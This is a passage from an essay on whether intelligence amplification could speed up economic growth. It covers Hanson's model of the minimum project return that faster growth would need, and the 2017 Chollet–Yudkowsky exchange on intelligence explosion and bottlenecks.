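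Nobody holds long-term rights to most investment opportunities, so competing investors rush into a promising project as soon as it offers a normal return. This competition eliminates the extra profit they could have made by waiting. Hanson's example is the race to make the dominant computer operating system, in which companies tried harder because they foresaw the rewards. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects hugely profitable may therefore leave growth unchanged. To speed up growth, it has to raise the return on the worst project that investors still think worth doing.

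He assumed that investors receive half of a project's benefits and other people the rest, so a market return of 5 per cent corresponds to a total return of 10 per cent. By his equations, for consumption per person to grow by 20 per cent a year, the market return would have to be 23 per cent, so the worst project in the world would have to yield 46 per cent in total. The share of the economy's capital devoted to making more capital would rise from about 34 to 47 per cent.

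Few technologies can improve the worst project, because most production needs land, energy, machinery, permits and several kinds of skilled worker. Hanson pointed out that free electricity generation would make little difference for a while, since most of the price of electricity pays for delivery. He concluded that no technology so far had met the condition. If the trend in saving continued, the gradual combined effect of all technologies might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half.

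One of Hanson's examples of a bottleneck was training people who understood both computers and the field where they wanted to use them. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but training was not. AI assistants have eased that shortage, since users can describe what they want in ordinary language. This brings IA nearer to his condition than it was in 1998. But a better-informed farmer still has to wait for the crop to grow, and a tool for thinking raises the return on his land only as far as ignorance was limiting it.

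Hanson's model assumes that people's evolved patience and attitude to risk stay the same, and it treats research as another kind of capital. Someone who thinks a few companies could grow explosively on their own, building their own machines and power supplies, could reject the part of the argument that depends on the world's worst project. But those companies would need very little from people, so this objection is about AI rather than better tools for human thinking.

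### Does civilisation already improve itself?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in his sceptical 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" that self-improvement is ordinary. Better robots build better robots, investors reinvest their profits, and people have long used books, mathematics and computers to make better books, mathematics and computers. He argued that most human intelligence lies in these shared tools rather than in individual brains, so a cleverer brain, human or artificial, would be one more improvement among many.

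Chollet argued that the loop does not explode because other parts of the system slow it down. In the podcast *François Chollet*, from AI Podcast Clips, he explained that improving one part of a system turns another into the bottleneck. His main example was science. He thought that progress in physics, mathematics and medicine had been roughly constant for decades despite an exponential rise in resources, partly because researchers had to study longer and specialise more narrowly, which is Jones's burden of knowledge.

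Yudkowsky replied nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems progress in a straight line. He argued that people have often got around bottlenecks, which is why the economy did not stop for lack of wheat in 1200. Feedback loops also run at very different speeds, so the safety of a slow one, such as an investment account, is no evidence that a fast one, such as a fission bomb, is safe.

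Yudkowsky also questioned whether brains had ever stopped being a bottleneck. He suggested that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might go 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that implies they spend about 98 per cent of their working time thinking and 2 per cent waiting for computers. The share for thinking seems high for a field where experiments can run for weeks. But even if it were only half, progress would nearly double, so brains would still be a bottleneck.

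Yudkowsky is right that the economy has grown exponentially, though steady exponential growth is not acceleration. He broadly accepted Chollet's description of science in recent decades, but blamed bureaucracies for much of the slowness and thought a single unified mind would avoid it. Bloom and colleagues also found that growing effort produced steady or slowing progress, much as Chollet described.

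Yudkowsky and Chollet's disagreement matters less for amplified people than for AI. Yudkowsky's reply on specialisation was that human brains do not scale, and that every newborn has to start learning from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge into a child. He meant this as a reason why a machine could escape Chollet's limit, but it is also a fair explanation of why people have not escaped it with the tools they have had so far.
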